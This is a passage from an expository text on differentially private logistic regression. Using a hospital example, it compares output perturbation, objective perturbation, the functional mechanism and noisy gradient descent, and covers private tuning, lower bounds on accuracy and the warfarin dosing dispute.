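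In output perturbation, 0.2 is the length of the noise whatever the data look like, but in objective perturbation it is the most the weights can shift. They shift that far only if the losses add no curvature and the penalty alone resists the tilt. Each patient adds curvature p(1 − p) along the direction of their own x, which is 0.25 for a patient with a predicted probability of 50% and 0.09 for one at 90%. For the hospital, with exact weights of length 2, the average is about 0.23. If the patients' vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over ten directions, each direction gets a tenth of that, about 0.02. The penalty adds 0.01, so the typical shift is 0.002/0.03, or about 0.07, a third of the limit.

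The table compares the two methods under these assumptions, using the same calculation of angles as before.

| Privacy budget ε | Output perturbation: mean shift | Predictions changed | Objective perturbation: mean shift | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3% | 0.07 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6% | 0.13 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 24% | 0.7 | 10% |

At ε = 0.1, objective perturbation raises the hospital's error rate by less than one percentage point, compared with about three for output perturbation. The advantage disappears at extremely small budgets such as ε = 0.01, where the determinants use half of the budget. The tilt then makes the weights so large that most predictions are near 0% or 100%, where the losses have almost no curvature.

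Objective perturbation's advantage grows as the penalty weakens. With Λ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, output perturbation adds noise of length 20, ten times the length of a weight vector of length 2. Objective perturbation uses almost half of its privacy budget on the determinants, but the data still contribute curvature of 0.02, so the noise typically shifts the weights by only about 0.2.

Dwork, Gopalan and colleagues explained the same effect in terms of sensitivity. The limit of 2/(nΛ) on one patient's influence is the global sensitivity, the worst case over all datasets. Local sensitivity is the largest change in the weights that replacing one record in the hospital's own dataset could cause, and it is often much smaller. They also considered directional local sensitivity, which measures the largest change separately for each direction, because a dataset may constrain the weights tightly in one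 direction and loosely in another.

Suppose two of the ten features are nearly identical glucose readings. The patients vary a lot in the sum of the two readings and hardly at all in the difference, so the data constrain the sum of the two weights well and their difference almost not at all. Objective perturbation moves the difference between the weights about five times as far as their sum, while output perturbation moves both equally. The larger change does little harm, since hardly any patient's score depends on the difference between the weights.

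If output noise were scaled to the local sensitivity, its size would reveal information about the data. In objective perturbation, the distribution of the noise vector b depends only on public numbers, and the minimization scales the noise's effect on the coefficients. The determinant factor accounts for the privacy loss this scaling adds, which for the hospital is half a percent of the privacy budget.

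Kifer, Smith and Thakurta (2012), in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression*, describe the worst-case guarantees of the two methods as very similar but note that objective perturbation did much better in experiments. They credit Dwork and her co-authors with part of the explanation, which is that objective perturbation distorts the weights much less on "nice" data.

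### How many people each method needs

Even the worst-case bounds favour objective perturbation once they concern the loss and not the distance the weights move. Let w be the exact weights and v the published ones. Since v minimizes the tilted objective, J(v) + (1/n) b·v is at most J(w) + (1/n) b·w. Rearranging gives

J(v) − J(w) ≤ (1/n) b·(w − v) ≤ ‖b‖² / (n²Λ).

With a limit on the length of b that holds except with probability q, Chaudhuri and colleagues get

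J(v) − J(w) ≤ 4d² log²(d/q) / (Λn²ε²).

The bound for output perturbation has Λ² in the denominator because its noise can fall in the direction where the objective is steepest. For the hospital at ε = 1 and q = 5%, the limit on the increase is 0.15 for output perturbation and 0.011 for objective perturbation. Both limits are far above the typical increases, which are about 0.0007 and 0.00007 respectively under the even-spread assumption.

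The sample-size bounds follow from this. As before, w₀ is a weight vector that the hospital would like to match, g is the excess logistic loss it will accept, and Λ is g/‖w₀‖². Leaving out constants and logarithms, objective perturbation needs n to exceed the largest of

‖w₀‖²/g², ‖w₀‖²/(gε) and d‖w₀‖/(gε).

Both methods share the term ‖w₀‖²/g², which ordinary training also needs, and the term d‖w₀‖/(gε). The third term is ‖w₀‖²/(gε) for objective perturbation and d‖w₀‖²/(g^(3/2) ε) for output perturbation.

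In the bound for objective perturbation, the term d‖w₀‖/(gε) comes from the noise and grows with d because the mean length of b does. The term ‖w₀‖²/(gε) comes from the determinants. It keeps nΛ large enough that they use at most half of the privacy budget. It doesn't contain d, because one patient affects at most one direction regardless of the number of features. The 2008 theorem lacked this term, and the correction added it. It matters only when ‖w₀‖ is larger than d.

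The largest privacy term for output perturbation is usually d‖w₀‖²/(g^(3/2) ε). This is the noise term of objective perturbation multiplied by ‖w₀‖/√g, so the gap between the methods widens when the weights are long or the hospital wants high accuracy. Hard problems typically have long weights, because when patients with and without the disease differ only slightly in their measurements, the model needs large weights to make confident predictions. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni point out that weights shorter than 1 can't give a good logistic model. Scores then stay between −1 and 1, and the loss can't fall below log(1 + 1/e), about 0.31.

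The next table evaluates the terms for d = 10 and g = 0.05. Because the constants are unknown, only comparisons between rows are informative.

| Requirement on n, without constants and logarithms | ‖w₀‖ = 2 | ‖w₀‖ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without privacy | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| Objective perturbation, privacy terms, ε = 1 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Objective perturbation, privacy terms, ε = 0.1 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
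| Output perturbation, privacy terms, ε = 1 | 3,600 | 89,000 |
| Output perturbation, privacy terms, ε = 0.1 | 36,000 | 894,000 |

With weights of length 10, the privacy terms for objective perturbation are smaller than the non-private requirement even at ε = 0.1. For output perturbation at the same ε, they are more than twenty times as large as that requirement. The noise term of objective perturbation exceeds the non-private term only when ε is smaller than dg/‖w₀‖, so a hospital with enough patients for high accuracy without privacy can also achieve it under a strict privacy budget.

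### Measured error on Adult and KDDCup99

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's 2008 simulations also tested objective perturbation on the artificial data from the previous section. Objective perturbation misclassified 14.3% of points in the version with a gap and 19.0% in the version with flipped labels, against about 30% and 33% for output perturbation. They drew the noise with the uncorrected algorithm, but with Λ = 0.01 and about 14,000 training points, the correction would have lengthened the noise by only about 4% at ε = 0.1. Output perturbation did better at the smallest privacy budgets they tried, though both methods were close to chance.

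In 2011 Chaudhuri and colleagues turned to two real datasets. The Adult dataset contains census-style data such as age, sex, education and occupation, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After removing incomplete records and turning each category into a separate yes-or-no feature, they had 45,220 people and 105 features. About a quarter of the people earn more than $50,000, so a model that always predicts "no" is wrong about 25% of the time. The KDDCup99 dataset describes network connections, and the task is to recognize denial-of-service attacks. They used 70,000 of its roughly five million connections, with 119 features, and always predicting "no" gives an error of 19%.

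They plotted error for budgets from 0.05 to 0.5 and printed exact figures for ε = 0.1, averaged over ten splits of the data and, for the private methods, 50 runs. These are the misclassification rates on Adult:

| Λ | Ordinary logistic regression | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 16.54% | 51.75% | 82.48% |
| 0.0003 | 16.94% | 49.28% | 26.94% |
| 0.001 | 17.58% | 43.10% | 23.69% |
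| 0.003 | 18.95% | 31.63% | 21.61% |
| 0.01 | 23.22% | 23.95% | 23.05% |
| 0.03 | 24.78% | 24.56% | 24.75% |

Ordinary logistic regression had its lowest error, 15.33%, with almost no regularization penalty. That is nine or ten percentage points lower than the error from always predicting "no". At ε = 0.1, objective perturbation kept about a third of this improvement and output perturbation about a tenth. At most of the plotted privacy budgets, output perturbation did only slightly better than always predicting "no".

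In the table, objective perturbation does best at Λ = 0.003, where its error is 6.3 points above the non-private best. Ordinary logistic regression with the same penalty is 3.6 points above that best, so more than half of the added error comes from the stronger penalty that the method needs, and the rest comes from the noise. Output perturbation does best at Λ = 0.01, where nearly all of the increase comes from the penalty.

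The 82.48% error is odd. Noise that swamps the data should give about 50% error on average, since the opposite noise vector is equally likely and would give roughly the opposite predictions. The paper doesn't explain why the reported average is so much higher. It reports the same figure for penalties of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷ because at ε = 0.1 the determinants would use up the privacy budget in all three cases, so the algorithm raises the total penalty to the same 0.00024. The figures for stronger penalties look plausible and don't depend on this one.

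On KDDCup99 at ε = 0.1, the best error rates were 0.16% for ordinary logistic regression, 1.13% for objective perturbation and 3.04% for output perturbation. The problem is easy, and both private methods had error rates far below the trivial model's 19%, but objective perturbation still made about seven times as many errors as the non-private model.

These results make both private methods look slightly better than they should. For each method, the authors used the Λ with the lowest measured error at ε = 0.1 and did not count that selection against the privacy budget. They also kept that Λ for every other budget on the curves. A looser budget would normally allow a weaker penalty, so the curves may understate the accuracy the methods can reach at ε = 0.5.

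### Choosing Λ without leaking

The chosen value of Λ can reveal information about patients in the data, even though it is a single number. Papernot and Steinke (2021) gave an example in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*. They trained a support vector machine on 40 points in two clusters and varied the weight on the loss relative to the penalty, which amounts to varying 1/Λ. Then they added eight outliers to one class. Putting more weight on the loss only lowered accuracy without the outliers, but with them accuracy was highest at a weight of about 8, so anyone who saw the chosen setting could tell whether the outliers were in the data. A common practice is to tune on the exact data, then train once with differential privacy at the chosen setting. This example shows why the privacy guarantee for the final training run doesn't cover the tuning.

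The 2011 remedy from the previous section trains one model per candidate Λ, each on separate patients. Chaudhuri and colleagues then choose a model that makes z mistakes on the held-out patients with probability proportional to exp(−εz/2). At ε = 1, a model with ten more mistakes than another is about 150 times less likely to be chosen. Each patient affects either the training of one model or the choice among models, and in both cases changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so the total privacy loss stays at ε. The candidate values must be fixed without looking at the private data.

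The random choice loses little accuracy unless ε is small. With probability at least 1 − q, the chosen model makes at most 2 log(m/q)/ε more mistakes than the best of the m candidates. For five candidates, q = 5% and ε = 1, that is at most about 9 extra mistakes among the 1,667 patients in the hospital's held-out part, or half a percentage point. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 92 mistakes, or 5.5 points.

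Splitting the data changes predictions more, since each model trains on only a sixth of the patients. With objective perturbation at ε = 1 and Λ = 0.01, the typical shift rises from 0.07 to about 0.4, and 6% of predictions change instead of 1%. The authors found the Adult dataset too small for this procedure and used the procedure only on KDDCup99. They trained each of five models on 60,000 to 120,000 connections, or 300,000 to 600,000 in total. At ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, objective perturbation had lower error than output perturbation at every size, and the error of both usually fell as the data grew.

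When every candidate is trained on all the data, the privacy losses of the separate runs add up. Papernot and Steinke note that for a fixed number of runs this can't be improved in general. Publishing only the best of m runs can still have a privacy loss of mε, because a poor published result reveals that all m runs turned out poorly, and each of those m events may be e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour.

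Making the number of runs random and keeping it secret limits the privacy loss from choosing the best model. A poor result may then mean that there was only one run. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that if the number of runs follows a geometric distribution, publishing the best model has a total privacy loss of 3ε, however many runs there are on average. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution, in which the probability of k runs is proportional to (1 − γ)^k/k for a chosen γ. Each run picks one of the candidate settings at random and must be private as a whole, including the score used to rank its model.

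For a total privacy loss of ε = 1, the hospital would run objective perturbation at ε = 0.5. It could train every model on the same 8,333 patients and rank them by a noisy count of mistakes on the other 1,667. Noise would then change about 2 to 3% of predictions, compared with 6% under the 2011 procedure. The drawback is that the number of runs is random. If the hospital sets the average to 10, there is a 27% chance that it trains only one model, with a randomly drawn Λ, and it can't try again without using more of the privacy budget.

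The factor of two or three is an upper bound that must hold for every private algorithm. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) found that the general bound for this kind of selection is tight in the worst case but not when the runs being compared use noisy gradient descent, so tuning such models may lose less privacy than the bound suggests.

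## Gaussian noise, noisy training steps and proven limits, 2012 to 2016

The original forms of output perturbation and objective perturbation both use noise whose mean length is proportional to the number of features d. This noise is tolerable for a hospital model with ten features. With 1,000 genetic markers and the same 10,000 patients, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, output perturbation would add noise of mean length 20 to weights that might have length 2. Between 2012 and 2016, researchers reduced this growth from d to √d by allowing a small δ, moved the noise into individual training steps, and proved how much accuracy every private method must lose in the worst case.

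### What a small δ buys

In 2012, Kifer and colleagues replaced the noise vector in objective perturbation, whose length follows a Gamma distribution, with Gaussian noise, drawn independently from a bell curve for each of the d coordinates. The squared length of the Gaussian vector is a sum of d squared draws, so its length grows with √d. They note that output perturbation allows a parallel improvement, and the calculation there is shorter.

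Suppose one patient can move the exact weights by at most s, and the hospital adds Gaussian noise b with standard deviation σ to each weight. The privacy loss of a published vector is the logarithm of its density under dataset D divided by its density under the neighbouring dataset D′. For the bell curve this works out as

privacy loss = s²/(2σ²) + s z/σ²,

where z is the part of b that lies along the line from w′ to w. Whatever d is, z is a single draw with standard deviation σ. The privacy loss therefore has mean ρ = s²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ, and the other d − 1 components of the noise don't affect it.

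No value of σ gives pure differential privacy, because z can be arbitrarily large. Large values are rare, and δ allows for them. Noise that gives pure differential privacy has to keep the privacy loss within ε for every possible output, even those that almost never occur, which is why the noise vector has to be so long when d is large.

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) developed the accounting by ρ, and *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives the standard conversion in both directions:

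ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)), or ρ = (√(log(1/δ) + ε) − √log(1/δ))².

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 this gives ρ = 0.0208. The hospital's s is 0.02, so σ = s/√(2ρ) is about 0.098 per weight. At d = 10 the noise has a length of about 0.31, while the noise for pure differential privacy has a mean length of 0.2, so the hospital would get both a weaker guarantee and a worse model. The next table again assumes exact weights of length 2 and patients spread evenly in all directions.

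| Features d | Pure noise: length | Predictions changed | Gaussian noise: length | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 3% | 0.31 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.48 | 7% | 0.48 | 7% |
| 100 | 2 | 25% | 0.98 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 47% | 3.1 | 32% |

The two noise vectors are equally long near d = 24. The number of patients and the penalty don't affect this crossover, because both lengths are proportional to 1/(nΛ), and ε hardly affects it. A smaller δ raises it. Kifer and colleagues regard the relaxed guarantee as very similar in meaning to the pure one when δ is below 1/n², which is 0.00000001 for the hospital. At that δ the crossover is near 38. The conversion through ρ adds a little more noise than a single draw needs. An exact calculation shows that 0.075 per weight is enough at δ = 0.00001, which puts the crossover near 14.

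For objective perturbation, Kifer and colleagues' noise formulas make Gaussian noise shorter than pure noise once d exceeds about 25. Their bounds on the increase in training loss, without constants, are ‖w‖ d log d/(nε) for pure noise and ‖w‖√(d log(1/δ))/(nε) for Gaussian noise. For a small model, the noise lengths are a better guide than these bounds, because the missing constants matter and the factor log d comes from a loose limit on the length of pure noise. At d = 10, for example, the bounds would already favour Gaussian noise, since d log d is 23 and the square root is 11. The bounds also assume a penalty tuned to the length of the exact weights, which is private, so the hospital would have to use a public upper limit.

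The same paper extended objective perturbation to problems with hard limits on the weights and to penalties with kinks, such as the lasso penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The 2011 proof had excluded both cases.

### The functional mechanism

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Mechanism*, kept δ at zero and simplified the loss instead. Write m for the margin y w·x. Near m = 0, the logistic loss is close to the quadratic

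log 2 − m/2 + m²/8.

If the hospital adds this up over all patients, the result depends on the records only through a short list of totals: the sum of y times each feature, and the sum of the product of each pair of features. These totals are as easy to protect as counts. The mechanism computes the coefficients of the quadratic, adds Laplace noise with scale (d²/4 + 3d)/ε to each one, and finds the weights that minimize the noisy quadratic. The last step uses only the noisy coefficients, not the records, so it is post-processing.

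For the hospital at ε = 1, the scale is 55. The noise on the ten linear coefficients alone has a typical length of about 250, while objective perturbation adds noise of mean length 20 to the same coefficients. Some of this excess is avoidable because Zhang and colleagues use a looser limit than necessary. They limit the sum of a patient's features by d, but a vector of length at most 1 can't have a sum above √d. Using √d reduces the scale to about 12.

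The noise on the quadratic coefficients can also leave the objective without a minimum. If the patients are spread evenly, they contribute a coefficient of 125 in every direction, and the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 78. With ten features, the noise almost certainly outweighs the 125 in some direction, and the noisy objective then decreases forever in that direction. Repeating the draw until a minimum exists would double the privacy loss to 2ε, so the method uses two repairs that depend only on the noisy numbers. It adds four standard deviations of the noise to every diagonal entry, then discards any direction whose coefficient is still not positive. For the hospital, the first repair adds 311, two and a half times what the patients contribute.

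The approximation is poor when scores are large. Zhang and colleagues prove an average error of at most 0.015, but only for scores between −1 and 1, and weights longer than 1 can produce scores outside that range. The quadratic equals (m − 2)²/8 + 0.19, so the method is a linear regression that tries to give every patient with diabetes a score of 2 and every patient without it a score of −2. It penalizes scores beyond these targets even though the diagnosis is correct. At m = 4, logistic regression gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 98% and a loss of 0.02, while the quadratic gives a loss of 0.69, the same as for a probability of 50%. The hospital would notice little of this, because its weights of length 2 never produce scores beyond 2, but with weights of length 10 the clearest cases could pull the dividing plane towards themselves. Unlike the noise, this error doesn't shrink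 as n grows.

Its developers tested the method on 370,000 US and 190,000 Brazilian census records, predicting whether a person's income exceeded a threshold, at privacy budgets from 0.1 to 3.2. The quadratic without noise misclassified about as many people as ordinary logistic regression. The private version misclassified slightly more, but far fewer than two competing methods that generate artificial data and train on it. These datasets suit the method because the quadratic's coefficients can reach a few thousand, while the noise has a scale of about 100 with 13 features and ε = 0.8.

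The tests did not include the obvious competitor, Chaudhuri and colleagues' objective perturbation, because Zhang and colleagues thought it could not handle standard logistic regression. They said it needs a label that is a probability, such as a 30% chance of diabetes, and not a yes or no. They also said the logistic loss lacks the convexity that the privacy proof requires.

Neither objection holds. Chaudhuri and colleagues used labels of +1 and −1 throughout, and their test on the Adult data predicted a yes-or-no income category. The logistic loss is convex because each patient adds curvature p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and this can't be negative. Cai, Wang and Zhang (2020) state this in *The Cost of Privacy in Generalized Linear Models* and write out the full matrix of second derivatives. The survey by Ji and colleagues also lists both methods as suitable for logistic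 regression.

Objective perturbation needs the regularization penalty for its privacy guarantee. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the logistic loss, which approaches zero as the weights grow. The functional mechanism formally needs no penalty, although its repair step adds a large one.

Matthew Fredrikson and co-authors used the functional mechanism in 2014 to predict doses of the drug warfarin from patients' genetic traits, and found the accuracy unacceptable even at ε = 5. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015), Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues used output perturbation with a carefully chosen penalty on the same data. They got accurate models at ε = 0.3 when they tuned the penalty privately, and at ε = 0.1 when they fixed it without looking at the data. These were linear regressions, for which the functional mechanism's quadratic approximation is exact,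 so approximation error can't explain the earlier failure. The likelier causes are the amount of noise and the repair step, which Wu and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

### Noise in every training step

Instead of adding noise once, the hospital can train by gradient descent and add some noise to each step. With n patients, a cap C on each gradient, a step size η and T steps, the algorithm is:

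1. Start at w = 0.
2. Compute each patient's gradient, −y x/(1 + exp(y w·x)), at the current weights. Shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Average the shortened gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate.
4. Add the gradient of the penalty, Λw, and move w by η times the result in the opposite direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete, publish w, and convert the total ρ into ε and δ.

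Replacing one patient changes the average in step 3 by at most 2C/n, so each step is a Gaussian release with ρ = (2C/n)²/(2σ²). The privacy losses of the steps add up, as do their means and variances, so the total ρ is T times the ρ of one step, even though each step starts from weights that earlier steps produced. The guarantee also covers someone who sees every intermediate set of weights.

The hospital can set C = 1 without shortening any gradients, because none is longer than 1. Replacing a patient then moves the average by at most 0.0002. For 100 steps at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, each step may use a hundredth of the total ρ of 0.0208, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0098 per coordinate. If the hospital instead added up the ε and δ of the steps, each step could use only ε = 0.01, and the noise would be about twelve times as large.

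Published formulas for this noise differ by a factor of two. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) gives σ² = 2T log(1/δ)/(nε)² for gradients of length at most 1, which is 0.0048 per coordinate here. This is correct when one person can change the average gradient by at most 1/n, as when a person is added or removed. But the paper's definition of privacy replaces one person with another, which requires twice as much noise.

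Noise of 0.0098 in each of ten coordinates has a length of 0.031, while the gradient at the start has a length of about 0.07. Every step is therefore noisy, but the errors of different steps partly cancel. With a step size of 1, the weights cover about 97% of the distance to the minimum in 100 steps, and the accumulated noise has a length of about 0.12. That noise changes about 2% of predictions, compared with 3% for output perturbation and 1% for objective perturbation in its pure form. With a step size of 4, the accumulated noise doubles and about 4% of predictions change. For a model this small, noisy gradient descent does not improve on objective perturbation, and it has more settings to choose.

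### From one pass to random batches

Training with noisy gradient steps predates 2012. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds*, credit Oliver Williams and Frank McSherry with the first study of the method and say that Williams and McSherry's approach to logistic regression inspired their own algorithm.

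Computing all n gradients at every step is slow for large datasets, so ordinary training often uses a small batch of records per step. *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates*, by Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate, made this private in 2013. They split the records into separate batches and used each batch once. Each person affects only one step, so every step can use the whole ε, and pure differential privacy is possible. The noise added at each step has mean length 2d divided by ε times the batch size. For the hospital at ε = 1, a batch of one patient gets noise of length 20 on a gradient no longer than 1, while a batch of 100 gets noise of length 0.2. This fits their experiments, in which single-record steps gave widely varying results and a moderately larger batch improved them a lot.

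But Bassily and colleagues point out that if each record is used only once, in separate batches, the guaranteed excess loss can't shrink faster than 1/√n. Their algorithm draws one random person from the whole dataset at each step and takes n² steps, which is 100 million for the hospital. The noise added at each step has a standard deviation in each coordinate about 87 times the greatest possible length of that person's gradient, and it becomes harmless only because it averages out over so many steps.

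The privacy proof first uses the fact that each step has only a 1/n chance of drawing a given patient, and the observer doesn't know who was drawn. This strengthens the step's guarantee by a factor of about n/2, an effect known as privacy amplification by sampling. The proof then adds up the steps with strong composition, a 2010 theorem under which the total ε of many small losses grows roughly with √T instead of T, in exchange for a small δ.

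Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, turned this into the version most people now use. They wanted to train neural networks and could not use output perturbation, because nobody has a useful limit on how far one person's data can move the final weights. Each record enters each batch independently with probability q. The algorithm shortens any individual gradient longer than C to length C, adds noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the gradients, and divides by the expected batch size. The privacy proof needs only the cap on each gradient, not convexity.

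Their main contribution was tighter accounting. Strong composition knows only the ε and δ of each step and ignores the shape of the noise. Abadi and colleagues track the whole distribution of the privacy loss through its moments, α(λ), which is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × privacy loss). These moments add up over the steps, and at the end

δ = the smallest value of exp(α(λ) − λε) over all λ.

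For Gaussian noise on the full dataset, α(λ) = ρλ(λ + 1), and minimizing over λ gives δ = exp(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)), the same result as the conversion through ρ. The method improves on that conversion when batches are random, because a simple formula in ρ no longer suffices. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" reports ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps, while strong composition gives 9.34 for the same training run. By the earlier table of beliefs, ε = 1.26 is a meaningful guarantee and 9.34 is almost none.

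In the hospital's case, q = 0.01 means batches of about 100 patients and noise of 0.04 per coordinate in each step. Averaged over 10,000 steps, the noise is 0.0004. If every step used all the patients, the averaged noise would be almost exactly the same for the same guarantee. Random batches take less computing time, because they use each record about 100 times instead of 10,000.

The user has more choices to make with this method than with the earlier ones. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes performance as highly sensitive to the cap C, the noise level, the step size and the batch size. It adds that strong composition can give a lower total privacy loss than the moments method when the overall ε is very small.

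In logistic regression, lowering the cap C reduces the noise proportionally but also changes the loss that training minimizes. Song and colleagues prove that, for convex models of this type, capped gradients are the gradients of a different convex loss, which matches the original until its slope reaches the cap and then continues as a straight line. With C = 0.5 and feature vectors of length 1, every misclassified patient contributes a gradient of the same size, however wrong the prediction was. Compared with C = 1, this halves the noise and makes the model less responsive to outliers. A much lower cap can leave a bias that no amount of data removes.

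### The least accuracy any method must lose

Bassily and colleagues also proved limits on how accurate private methods can be, for weights of length at most 1 and losses with a slope of at most 1. For every pure ε-private method, there is a dataset on which the average training loss exceeds its minimum by at least order d/(nε). For methods with a δ well below 1/n, the excess is at least of order √d/(nε). If the weights may have length up to R, both limits are R times as large.

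In their hard cases, each person has a vector x with entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is −w·x. The best w of length 1 points in the direction of the average x. A private method that found a good w would therefore find the approximate direction of this average, but earlier researchers had proved limits on how accurately private methods can estimate such averages.

The limit for pure privacy rests on a counting argument due to Moritz Hardt and Kunal Talwar. In d dimensions, the number of sign patterns that point in clearly different directions can grow exponentially with d. Each pattern is given a dataset in which M people have that pattern and the other people's vectors cancel out. Any two of these datasets differ in at most M records, so the probability of any result differs between them by at most a factor of e^(εM). If a method finds the right direction at least half the time on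 every dataset, then on any one dataset it must also land near each of the other directions with probability at least e^(−εM)/2. There are exponentially many directions and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so M has to be at least of order d/ε. If M is a little smaller, the method fails on some dataset, and its average loss there is too high by about M/n, which is of order d/(nε).

This argument fails when δ is positive, because δ is far larger than the tiny probabilities the argument relies on. Mark Bun and co-authors instead used fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers designed to trace pirated copies to their buyers. An accurate average correlates slightly with the record of each person in it, and over many features these correlations add up to evidence that the person took part. Privacy limits the evidence about each person, while accuracy requires a certain total across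 all n people, so both are possible only when n is at least of order √d/ε. *The Power of Sampling* (2021) notes that most lower bounds of this kind are proved using averages and fingerprinting codes.

The 2014 proofs use a linear loss rather than the logistic loss, but the bound for pure differential privacy also holds for logistic regression with weights of length at most 1. The people whose vectors cancel can be replaced with people whose features are all zero. Their logistic loss is log 2 whatever the weights are, so the counting argument still works, with a different constant. The limit on the length of the weights is essential to this bound, and later work avoids the dependence on d by dropping the limit.

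Bassily and colleagues concluded that objective perturbation was already optimal for smooth losses, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithms improved the guarantees by a factor of √n only for losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss. Because the logistic loss is smooth, noisy gradient descent did not improve the worst-case rate for logistic regression.

The bounds describe the worst dataset, so a hospital may do much better. With d = 10, ε = 1 and weights up to length 2, the bounds are of order 0.002 for pure privacy and 0.0006 when δ is allowed. The estimate for objective perturbation on evenly spread patients was an increase of about 0.00007. If the loss has a fixed amount of curvature in every direction, the lower bounds fall to order d²/(n²ε²) for pure privacy and d/(n²ε²) when δ is allowed.

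Cai and colleagues later proved lower bounds on the distance between the published weights and the true ones for a family of models that includes logistic regression. This distance matters to a medical researcher who wants to report the effect of blood pressure and not just make predictions. Noisy gradient descent adds an error of order d²/(n²ε²) to the squared distance, and no private method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

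None of these results limits the misclassification loss, since a higher logistic loss need not change any decision, and the linear loss in the 2014 proofs doesn't involve labels. A separate argument does give a limit. Suppose ten of the 10,000 patients each have one feature that equals 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, and all the other patients have only zeros. The sign of one weight then decides the prediction for each of the ten. Exact training gets all ten right. At ε = 1, changing one patient's diagnosis changes the probability of a positive weight by at most a factor of e. If both diagnoses are equally likely, a private model can be right about that patient at most 73% of the time, so on average it misclassifies at least 2.7 of the ten.

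With a smaller ε, the same argument works for groups of 1/ε identical patients. The unavoidable increase in the error rate on such data is about 0.27 d/(nε), as long as n is at least d/ε, and a small δ barely changes it. For the hospital, this is 0.03 percentage points at ε = 1 and 0.27 at ε = 0.1. For a dataset with as many people and features as Adult, it is about 0.6 points at ε = 0.1. Objective perturbation lost 6.3 points on the real Adult data at the same ε, so this argument does not rule out methods that lose as little as a tenth of that.

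## Accuracy and leakage measured on real data, 2015 to 2020, and what later tests add

The proven limits describe the worst possible dataset. Real data can be much easier, and a poor method can lose far more accuracy than the limits require. A dispute over a medical dataset showed how much the choice of method matters.

### The warfarin dispute

The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, varies a lot between people. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little can allow a stroke. An international consortium collected patients' age, height, weight, race, partial medical history and two genetic markers, along with the dose that worked for each patient. The dataset in the dispute has about 3,000 patients and 14 features.

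The models are linear regressions, and a logistic model with the same penalty would need less noise. With a weight vector of length at most 1 and doses scaled to between −1 and 1, the slope of the squared-error loss can reach 4, while the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1. One patient can therefore move a linear model up to four times as far.

The functional mechanism had failed on these data even at ε = 5, and in response Wu and colleagues used output perturbation. At ε = 0.2, output perturbation had a mean squared error of 1.82, against 22.57 for the functional mechanism. The 1.82 comes from an idealized version that chose its penalty by looking at the data and did not count that choice against the privacy budget. A second version set the penalty Λ to √(d/(nε)), which uses only public numbers, and its error was never more than 0.1 higher. Wu and colleagues also simulated how patients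 would respond to the predicted doses, and the estimated risks of death, bleeding and stroke were much lower than with the functional mechanism.

A third version tuned its settings privately by training each candidate on separate patients. It tried 24 combinations of penalty and weight limit, so each model had only about 120 patients. This probably explains why it needed a larger privacy budget than the fixed rule to be accurate. Objective perturbation did about as well as output perturbation. The original failure was therefore specific to one method, and is little evidence of how much differential privacy reduces accuracy on data of this size.

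The more accurate models were also more vulnerable to model inversion, an attack in which someone who knows a patient's dose and background uses the published model to guess a genetic marker. At ε = 0.2, the attack was right for 45% of patients with output perturbation and 35% with the functional mechanism. At ε = 0.5, training on 90% of the available patients instead of 10% cut the model's squared error from 5.05 to 2.9 but also raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 40%.

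These patients came from the validation set, so the models were not trained on their records. The attack relies on a real link between the gene and the dose. As in the smoking example, differential privacy does not limit such inferences, and a better model makes them easier.

### Bolting noise onto ordinary training

The original proof for output perturbation assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. Xi Wu and five others removed this assumption in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (2016). Their method runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the records in random order and takes a small step after each one or each small batch. It adds noise only once, after training.

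Suppose the hospital trains on D and on a neighbouring dataset D′ in the same order. If the loss is convex and the step is small, a step that uses a patient in both datasets can't push the two weight vectors further apart. A step that uses the replaced patient adds at most 2η to the gap, where η is the step size. After k passes with batches of b patients, the gap is at most 2kη/b. With a penalty and suitably shrinking steps, every step also pulls the two vectors together. The gap then stays below 2L/(nΛ) however many passes the hospital makes, where L is the greatest possible length of one patient's gradient, penalty included.

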